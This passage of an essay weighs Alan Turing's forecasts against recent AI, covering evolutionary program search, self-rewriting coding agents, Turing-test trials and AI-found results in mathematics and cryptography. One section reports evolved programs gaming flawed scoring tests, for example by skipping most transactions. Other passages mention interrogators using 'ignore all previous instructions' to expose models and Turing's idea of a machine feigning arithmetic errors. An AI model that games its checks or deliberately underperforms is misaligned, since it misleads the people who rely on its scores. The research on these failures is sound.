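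For very large matrices, the exponent matters most because it determines how fast the work grows with size. Repeating the 48-multiplication method takes about *n*^2.79 steps for *n* × *n* matrices, against *n*^2.81 for Strassen's. Mathematicians already had other methods with an exponent of about 2.37, so AlphaEvolve never held the record for the lowest exponent. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. A computer has checked part of the proof (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). Shpilka had already written an independent account of the faster method (2026, *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*).

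The proof leaves the 4 × 4 record of 48 multiplications in place, because it implies only that a method of this kind needs at least 4^2.25, which rounds up to 23. AlphaEvolve could not have proved such a lower bound. An evolutionary search finds better methods by scoring individual programs, and a lower bound is a claim about every possible method.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

A coding agent is a language model together with a program that gives it tools, such as a file editor, and instructions on how to proceed. That program is code, so the agent can edit it. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built an evolutionary search on this idea. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine, which changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues tested each change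 instead.

The experiment started with one simple agent. In each of 80 rounds, the computer chose a parent, favouring agents that scored well and had few offspring. The parent studied records of its own failures, proposed a new feature and wrote it into a copy of its code. The computer stored the new agent if it could still edit code. Agents that had lost this ability were sterile, like von Neumann's machines with a damaged constructor.

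The best agent solved 50% of SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The useful changes included editing a few lines instead of replacing a whole file, and making several attempts and choosing the best.

Two comparisons suggest that the design mattered. When the original agent made all the changes, so that improving the agents did not improve the editing, progress soon slowed. When the computer kept only the latest agent, one bad change held back all the agents that came after it. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have missed it.

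The gains also don't seem to be due to luck. The strongest agents were tested on 200 SWE-bench problems, where chance typically moves a score by about 3.5 points, and the gain was about 30. The best agent also kept its advantage when Zhang and colleagues replaced its language model with a newer one, solving 59.5% of problems compared with 19% for the original design. But evolution changed only the program around the model, while the model and the rules for choosing parents stayed fixed. One run also took about two weeks.

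Later systems have loosened some of these limits. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent partly by how productive its descendants are, and Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it works on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure that produces their modifications.

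### Evolution against repeated sampling

A strong language model can often write a good program without any evolution. To find out what evolution adds, one can ask the same model for many separate programs, keep the best, and compare it with the evolved program when both methods use the same amount of compute. Novikov and colleagues made a related comparison, in which the model received the same starting program every time. The full AlphaEvolve did clearly better on both tasks they tried.

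Later comparisons with open-source systems are less favourable. Gideoni and colleagues gave each method $20 per problem on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Separate sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary system, on four of the nine. They also tried a method that has inheritance and variation but almost no selection. It shows the model earlier programs picked at random from those that ran, whatever their scores, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems.

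How people set up the problem mattered more. When Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the uncertainty inequality, all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement nearly 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's with the old formulation. ShinkaEvolve found its best circle packing in all three runs with expert hints, but in only one without them.

Cheap methods do not always do as well, though. One problem is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve raised the record from 592 to 593, while none of the $20 searches exceeded 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge, so this gap does not show how much evolution itself contributed.

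Evolution takes more tokens than separate sampling to produce the same number of programs, because an evolutionary system sends earlier programs to the model with every request. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, found that each evolved program used about six times as many tokens as a separate sample. They compared three evolutionary systems with sampling on five tasks. With equal tokens, evolution led by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 cases. It led by 23–28% in the other three, all on one geometry problem where small changes to a good program kept improving the result.

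These results still leave reasons to use evolution. When the comparison ended, evolution was still improving, while sampling had nearly stopped. A small lead can also matter, since the newer record for 26 circles is only 0.005% better than AlphaEvolve's. Correcting for token use also made less difference than the paper's title suggests. After the researchers removed invalid programs, evolution's average lead was 9% with equal numbers of programs and 7% with equal tokens.

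In *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) separated two parts of the loop: revising a program after testing it, and keeping a store of many parents. They gave each method 600,000 tokens (about four dollars) for each of 40 programming contest problems.

| Method | Programs tested per problem | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Separate samples, never revised | 96 | 1,426 |
| ShinkaEvolve, with a store of parents | 27 | 1,402 |
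| Revise one program for a few rounds, then start afresh | 54 | 1,560 |
| The same, but usually restart from the best program so far | 41 | 1,542 |

Revising programs added more than 100 points, and the difference between the two ways of revising them was too small to be reliable. The store of parents did not help enough to justify its cost, because the extra programs took up almost half of each request and left money for fewer tests. Doubling ShinkaEvolve's budget did not close the gap. At this scale, hill climbing with fresh starts therefore works better than a population. Longer searches may need more variety, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did, but nobody has yet shown at equal cost that AlphaEvolve's largest results needed it.

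### Programs that exploit the score

Selection favours whatever raises the score, including exploiting mistakes in the test. One task in *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) was to schedule three batches of 100 database transactions so that they finished as soon as possible. The test checked that no transaction appeared twice but not that all of them appeared. The highest-scoring program scheduled one transaction from each batch and skipped the other 297, and it scored about five times as high as programs that scheduled every transaction. When the researchers counted only complete schedules, evolution's lead over sampling on this task fell to 2–4%.

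Once such a program appears, it is often chosen as a parent, and the trick spreads. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used it. Like Wiener's bottle factory, the program does exactly what it is scored on. Georgiev and colleagues found the same "cheating phenomenon" in mathematics. For instance, if a function must never be negative but the test checks it only at certain points, a program can find one that dips below zero between them.

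A correct test may still give the search too little guidance. Georgiev and colleagues looked for arrangements of cylinders in which every pair touches. Counting the touching cylinders would have given no credit for a near miss, so they used a score based on the distances between them, which worked better and faster. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need experiments by hand, because the loop depends on an automatic score. The need for an automatic score rules out much of science and most of what a teacher would want to judge in Turing's child machine.

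Selection can also use up the variety it depends on. *EvoX* (2026) describes a system that evolves its own search strategy as well as its programs. Oved and colleagues found that its runs stopped improving after about 60 of 200 rounds on a task of assigning language models to computers, although another system found a better program. Designers try to preserve variety with separate populations, stores of unusual programs or several different language models. Georgiev and colleagues found that adding a weaker model sometimes helped, apparently because it made different suggestions.

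### The model that evolution did not produce

The quality of the proposals depends on the language model, which was trained by gradient descent on human writing. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve was best at results that current mathematics could already produce, but for which nobody had taken the time to find the right combination of standard ideas. They thought it was probably the wrong tool where progress needs deep new insight. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) treats proposing good mutations as a skill distinct from general ability, so a stronger model does not always propose better ones.

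These systems support Turing's remark about reasoned mutations. But they start with a model that can already read, program and explain its choices, so they do not confirm his larger expectation that a process resembling evolution would help produce an intelligent machine. The closest they come to changing that model is speeding up its training. AlphaEvolve made one of the main calculations in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%.

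To test Turing's plan itself, a system would have to vary how a model learns and train each version from the start, as researchers already do with small models. Zhang and colleagues suggested letting agents rewrite their own training programs, but left it for later because training takes so much computing. A trial in Xu and colleagues' experiment cost around ten cents, whereas each trial in Turing's plan would require training a model from start to finish.

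## How Turing's concrete forecasts came out

Nobody has tried Turing's whole plan for producing an intelligent machine, but some of his predictions included dates, quantities or particular tasks, so people can now check them against what happened. A prediction deserves the most credit if it was specific enough to fail, came true at about the time its author expected, and came true for the reason he gave. The reason matters because someone who was right by accident may well be wrong about what comes next. For example, Good's prediction of an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century was specific but failed on timing.

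### The size of the machine

Turing wrote in 1950 that estimates of the brain's storage ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. He leaned towards the lower figures, and thought the brain used most of its storage for visual impressions and only a very small fraction for the higher types of thinking. Players in the imitation game exchange only text, so he said he would be surprised if a program needed more than 10^9 digits to play well, at least against a blind person. This limit was about 6,000 times the storage of the Manchester computer.

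The storage Turing forecast arrived in time. Large computers with disk stores reached 10^9 binary digits by the late 1960s, and by 2000 an ordinary home computer had about that much in working memory alone. But nobody has shown that a program of that size can play the imitation game well. The table compares Turing's figure with the sizes of some language models, counting 16 binary digits for each adjustable number.

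| | Binary digits |
|---|---|
| The Manchester computer in 1950 | 1.65 × 10^5 |
| Turing's figure for the imitation game | 10^9 |
| GPT-2, smallest version (OpenAI, 2019) | 2 × 10^9 |
| Llama 3.1, largest version (Meta, 2024) | 6.5 × 10^12 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI, 2025) | 1.6 × 10^13 |
| Turing's range for the brain | 10^10 to 10^15 |

The small GPT-2 writes grammatical sentences but soon becomes incoherent. The large Llama model has played the imitation game successfully, but it is about 6,500 times the size that Turing thought sufficient. Engineers can store each of the model's numbers in 4 binary digits instead of 16 with little loss, which reduces the factor to about 1,600, and a model built only for small talk might be smaller still. Turing's range for the brain's storage capacity has held up better. If each of the brain's roughly hundred trillion connections stores a few binary digits,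 the total is near the top of his range, though he favoured the bottom.

In his Illinois lectures of December 1949, von Neumann estimated that the brain had about a million times as many components as a large computer, but that the computer's components worked about 5,000 times as fast. Together, these figures put the brain ahead by a factor of 200. He warned that even this comparison overstated the computer's capacity. One reason is that a fast component replacing many slow ones has to do their work in sequence and store the intermediate results, and computers of the time had very little memory.

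Von Neumann also estimated the brain's memory in his unfinished lectures on the computer and the brain. He assumed that 10^10 nerve cells each take in 14 binary digits a second for 60 years and that the brain forgets nothing, which gives 2.8 × 10^20 digits. This is almost certainly far too high, since each connection between nerve cells would have to store nearly three million digits.

By von Neumann's method of comparing parts, Nvidia's Blackwell chip of 2024 is ahead of the brain by a factor of more than 20 million. It has 208 billion transistors, while the brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, and a transistor can switch roughly ten million times as fast as a nerve cell can fire. Yet a large language model usually needs several such chips, and no model matches people at everything, so a nerve cell evidently does much more than a transistor. Von Neumann's estimate was a good reason to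 think the computers of 1949 were too small, but it could not show how large they would have to be.

His calculation also shows that Turing was wrong to think computers were probably already fast enough. Turing reasoned that their parts worked about a thousand times as fast as nerve cells, but billions of nerve cells work at the same time. The large Llama model does about 810 billion operations to produce a single word or part of a word. The Manchester computer, which did roughly a thousand operations a second, would have needed 26 years to do that many.

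Turing had changed his mind by January 1952. In a BBC discussion, Max Newman objected that the Manchester computer could work out perfect chess only if nobody minded waiting thousands of millions of years. Turing answered that this question of time would involve "all the real technical difficulty". Jack Copeland quotes the exchange in his introduction to Turing's 1950 paper.

### The imitation game by 2000

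Turing's best-known and most specific forecast was that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. Guessing would give a 50% chance. A machine meets the forecast if it fools at least three interrogators in ten.

Turing's standard for passing the test is harder to meet than the 70% that many people have treated as the pass mark. He first described a game in which a man pretends to be a woman while a real woman tries to help the interrogator. He then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether interrogators would be wrong as often as before. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, ran the game with men and women and found that only 16 of 37 interrogators (43%) identified the players correctly.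 This is no better than guessing, so to meet Turing's standard a machine has to reduce interrogators' accuracy to about 50%.

Turing gave a much later date in the 1952 discussion with Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, which Copeland reprints in *The Essential Turing* (Turing, 2004). Newman supposed that it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, and Turing agreed, saying "at least 100 years". He may have had a harder game in mind than in 1950, or become less optimistic.

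By 2000, no program had clearly met the 1950 forecast. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest for conversation programs that ran from 1991 to 2019, later offered $25,000 for a program that convinced half the jury that it was human, but no program ever won that award. In 2014 the program Eugene Goostman convinced a third of the judges in a contest held by the University of Reading, and the organisers announced that it had passed the Turing test. It had met the 70% figure, 14 years late, but it posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave it an excuse for poor English and ignorance.

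The best evidence comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). In each of 1,023 games, an interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a program at the same time, on a split screen, and after at most five minutes decided which was the person. The games were played by two groups, psychology undergraduates in San Diego and people who take part in online studies for pay. Jones and Bergen also included ELIZA, a 1960s program that follows simple rules, to check whether the interrogators were paying attention.

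Jones and Bergen gave some of the language models a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with some background on the game and recent news. They also told others to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang, in addition to giving them the same instruction and background. The table shows how often interrogators were right.

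| Program | Undergraduates | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 31% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 with the persona | 55% | 35% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 72% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 without it | 74% | 53% |
| GPT-4o without it | 83% | 75% |
| ELIZA | 82% | 73% |

With the persona, both models easily met Turing's 1950 forecast and the harder standard of about 50%. Without it, they met the forecast only with the online participants. ELIZA came within three percentage points of meeting it with that group, so the forecast was easier to meet than it seems. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be the human because its replies were sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI. Interrogators in 2000, who had never used a polite chatbot, would have had less reason to make that mistake.

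### Objections to the trials

The five-minute conversations contained only about eight messages each, so Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games that lasted 15 minutes, with about 22 messages per conversation. The extra time did not help interrogators, who were right in 41% of games against GPT-5 and 44% against Llama 3.1, both with the persona, and in 83% against ELIZA.

Temtsin and colleagues set no time limit and got the opposite result. Of 37 interrogators, 36 identified the computer, which was running GPT-4-Turbo. The extra time probably does not explain the difference, because interrogators took 14 minutes on average and the length of a game did not predict whether they were right. The model and its instructions are a more likely explanation. GPT-4-Turbo was older than the models that succeeded in the other trials, and the researchers had told it to answer in formal language, which made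 it sound less like a student chatting.

If instructions matter this much, the people who write them may deserve part of the credit for the success. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, reduced that help by having ChatGPT 5.2 write its own instructions from the description that the human players received. The games had no time limit and were played in Finnish, which the researchers expected to be harder because models are trained on much less Finnish than English. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 too uncertain to count. With so few games, the true rate of right verdicts could be anywhere from about a third to nearly two thirds, but even the top of that range is below 70%. The researchers did help the model in one way, by telling it to make each answer about as long as the human player's.

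People do better in other formats. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) reports that people told humans and programs apart with 72% accuracy in group discussions that included several of each. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports 73% for spoken conversations, though Turing deliberately excluded the voice from his test. In *Who are you?* (2026), Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues had a program imitate one member of their team to that person's friends and colleagues, who picked the real person in 13 of 20 rounds. With so few rounds, that result could be due to guessing.

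Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over real people 73% of the time, whereas a perfect imitation would be chosen half the time. They noticed some difference between the two players but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a player matches the interrogator's idea of a person. In the Finnish games, judges who relied on colloquial language were wrong more often than right, because they took slang as a sign of a human author and the model used it freely.

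Turing expected interrogators to ask about poetry, chess and arithmetic. In the five-minute games, only 12% of conversations included questions about knowledge or reasoning, while 61% included small talk. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or told the other player to ignore all previous instructions. Not knowing something was also a fairly reliable sign that a player was human. Turing did foresee that a machine could give itself away by being too capable, and wrote that it would deliberately make mistakes in arithmetic. In one of his sample exchanges, the player takes 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gives an answer that is wrong by 100.

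Claude Shannon and John McCarthy raised a more basic objection in 1956. In principle, a machine could win the game by looking up its answers in a table that gives a suitable reply at each point in every possible conversation, and few people would say that it was thinking. Nobody could build such a table, because there are about 10^1,431 strings of 1,000 letters and spaces. Copeland replies in his introduction to Turing's paper that Turing offered a test for machines in the actual world and did not define thinking. The objection therefore shows that winning does not guarantee thought in every imaginable case, but it gives little reason to suppose that a real program wins by looking up whole conversations.

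### Why the date was wrong

Turing's 1950 forecast came true about 25 years late, counting from the trials that began in 2023. His 1952 forecast was for 2052 at the earliest, which was too pessimistic if the recent trials count as a game with no questions barred. It may still prove right for expert interrogators with hours to spend, since none of these trials tested that.

Turing thought the problem was mainly one of programming and that engineering would probably keep up. In 2000, programmers lacked both the right methods and fast enough machines. Training the large Llama model took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The fastest computer of 2000 performed about 5 trillion a second, so it would have needed about 240,000 years. Even a model that needed a thousandth as many operations would have taken 240 years to train. Turing was right that teaching would work better than writing the whole program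 by hand, but he greatly underestimated how much computing the teaching would take.

In the same passage, he predicted that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". This is harder to check. People said that chess computers were thinking long before 2000, usually without meaning much by it, and AI companies now use the word for the work a model does before it answers. But anyone who seriously claims that a language model thinks can still expect to be contradicted.

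### Five fields for a machine without a body

In his 1948 report, Turing suggested five fields in which a machine could be useful with no body and at most some organs of sight, speech and hearing. He gave no dates, so these were not strictly forecasts, but he did say which fields looked easier and why. He considered a field suitable if it required little contact with the outside world.

| Field | Turing's view in 1948 | What machines have done |
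|---|---|---|
| Games | Suitable | Beat the world champions at chess (1997) and Go (2016) |
| Learning languages | The most impressive, but hardly feasible without senses and movement | Hold conversations in many languages (early 2020s) |
| Translation | Fairly suitable | Translate everyday text well between major languages (late 2010s) |
| Cryptography | Suitable, and perhaps the most rewarding | Found a serious weakness in a proposed standard (2026) |
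| Mathematics | Fairly suitable, preferably where diagrams matter little | Solved famous open problems (2026) |

Turing's reasoning worked best for games. He named chess, noughts and crosses, bridge and poker. A Cambridge computer played noughts and crosses in 1952, and by 2019 a program could beat professionals at six-player poker. A program needs no information from outside the game, so it can practise against itself millions of times. AlphaZero learned chess this way in 2017, given only the rules. Bridge is the least complete success. In 2022 a program did better than eight champions, but in a version that left out the bidding, where partners have to communicate by a code.

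Turing's main mistake was about learning languages, which he thought depended "rather too much on sense organs and locomotion to be feasible". By 1950 he was more hopeful and cited Helen Keller, but she still had touch, while most language models first learned from text alone. Turing could not have known how much text people would put online, or how much a learner can pick up about the world from it.

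Turing may have been right that a machine without a body lacks something. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier imitation game among rock climbers in which a language model got the facts and the slang right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. But Jones and Bergen found that questions about human experiences were among the least effective ways to detect a machine. The text that models are trained on often describes love or wind on one's face, but climbers know details that few people write down.

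Translation came sooner than conversation, but much later than its early supporters expected. In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated about 60 Russian sentences into English with 250 words and six grammar rules. Léon Dostert, who led the project, suggested that machines might translate in important fields within three to five years. In 1966 a committee advising the American government found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and most of the funding ended. Good translation of everyday text arrived after programs began to learn from large collections of translated documents. People still check machine translations of contracts and medical instructions, and translation is worse for languages with little written text.

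### Cryptography and mathematics in 2026

Turing thought the most rewarding field for thinking machines might be cryptography, which he knew well. He compared a codebreaker to a physicist. The intercepted messages correspond to the evidence, the cipher system to the laws of nature, and the day's key to a physical constant that has to be determined. Cryptography suits a digital computer better than physics does because its problems consist entirely of separate symbols.

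For decades, computers helped codemakers at least as much as codebreakers, because they made strong ciphers easy to use. Turing gave a small example in 1950, a program he had written for the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict its reply to a new number.

AI systems have recently begun to find cryptographic weaknesses that specialists had missed. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, Anthropic (July 2026) reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital messages that was meant to be safe even from quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two years of expert review. The attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs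 to find, and it effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, so halving it from 128 to 64, for example, reduces an attack from 2^128 steps to 2^64, about 18 billion billion times fewer. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com (September 2026).

Old ciphers fit Turing's comparison with physics more exactly, because the codebreaker has only the messages and must infer the system. In October 2026, AFP reported in *'Mixed feelings'* that an engineer had taken six hours to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals using GPT-6 Astra. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps a list of unsolved historical ciphers, told the agency that people had cracked most of them with AI since mid-September.

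In 1950 Turing himself used the Manchester computer to look for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, then an open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis is about where a certain function equals zero, and it has consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. The machine checked the first 1,104 zeros and found no exception before it broke down. In November 2026, a proof found with AI showed that no counterexample exists.

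This was one of many results that autumn. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026), an analysis on the website LessWrong, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months. The previous record for a full year was four. Turing's advice to avoid branches that rely on diagrams turned out to be unnecessary. In December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a problem in topology, where people use diagrams heavily. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, December 2026) reports that the main result has a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Some of the most famous problems are still open, including whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

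Turing's rule about contact with the outside world therefore helps explain why machines became good at mathematics and cryptography, since a computer can test a proof or a decoded message without such contact. But the rule wrongly suggests that a machine would succeed in these fields well before it learned a language. The systems that solved these problems are language models, which learned to read and write first and then used what people had written about mathematics and codes.

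### Bolder and more doubtful contemporaries

Turing's forecasts look better beside those of his contemporaries. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research in the United States, published four predictions for the next ten years.

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competing | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
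| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | In 1976 a computer helped prove the four-colour theorem, which people had conjectured; AI systems have since proved major results |
| A computer will write music that critics find valuable | In 1997 an audience took a program's piece for a work by Bach, but critics disagree about such music |
| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs or statements about them | This has not happened |

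Simon and Newell's forecasts were at least as specific as Turing's. They were right that a computer would play championship chess, but wrong about the date and partly wrong about the method. They had good evidence that computers could reason, because in 1956 their program Logic Theorist had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of a famous book on logic. They relied on heuristics, rules of thumb that direct a search towards promising steps. But the number of possible steps multiplies at each stage, so a method that works for short proofs may fail on longer ones. Deep Blue did use heuristics, but it also depended on examining about 200 million positions a second, which no computer of the 1950s could approach.

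Jefferson, who demanded a sonnet written from real emotion, erred in the other direction, at least in part. In the passage of his 1949 lecture that Turing quotes, he also said that no mechanism could feel "grief when its valves fuse" or be "warmed by flattery", though he thought it would be easy to signal such feelings artificially.

Language models now write sonnets on request. In a 2024 study by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, people who tried to tell ChatGPT's poems from those of well-known poets were right only 47% of the time, and they rated ChatGPT's poems higher on average. Most participants had little experience of poetry, so the study does not show that ChatGPT is the equal of Shakespeare, but it does show that producing acceptable verse was not the obstacle Jefferson's example suggests. His claim about feeling remains open because there is no agreed test for whether a machine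 feels anything. Turing replied that we have no such test for other people either, and that it is polite to assume that everyone thinks.

Jefferson doubted that machines would ever feel emotions, but he gave no date and named no task that would have settled the matter. His doubts were therefore much harder to prove wrong than Simon and Newell's predictions.

### How hindsight selects the hits

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In an experiment Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who had read the outcome of an obscure historical conflict judged that outcome much more likely than people who had read the same account without its ending.

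Selection makes the effect stronger. If 100 writers each make five yes-or-no predictions by tossing a coin, about three of them will get all five right, and later readers will mainly hear about those three. Turing was not guessing, but his fame today depends partly on the success of computers and AI. If neural networks had failed, historians would have had less reason to reread his 1948 report, and fewer people would know what he said about learning.

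Later readers can match a vague forecast to several different events. Turing wrote in 1950 that machines might help to make up their own programs, and called such things "possibilities of the near future, rather than Utopian dreams". This fits both the first programs that translated instructions into machine code, which appeared within two years, and the agents that rewrote their own code in 2025, so Turing deserves little credit for predicting either. Readers can also choose between his two dates for the imitation game, quoting the fifty years to praise his optimism or the hundred to praise his caution.

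Admirers also tend to leave out Turing's misses, above all telepathy. He wrote in 1950 that the statistical evidence for it was "overwhelming", and treated it as a serious difficulty for his test. He imagined an interrogator asking both players to name the suits of 400 hidden cards. Guessing gives about 100 right answers. A machine might get 104 and a telepathic man 130, a score that chance would produce less than once in a thousand attempts. The interrogator could then identify the man, so Turing proposed putting the players in a "telepathy-proof room".

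Turing probably had in mind the card experiments of J. B. Rhine in the United States and Samuel Soal in London. Betty Markwick showed in 1978 that Soal had altered his records. Careful attempts to repeat such results have generally failed. Turing's arithmetic was sound, but a very improbable score rules out only luck, and he did not consider fraud or careless procedure.

In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Turing defended publishing conjectures as long as the author makes clear which statements are proved facts. His forecast about the imitation game, which he labelled a belief, came true about 25 years late. He also presented the evidence for telepathy as established, although it was worthless.
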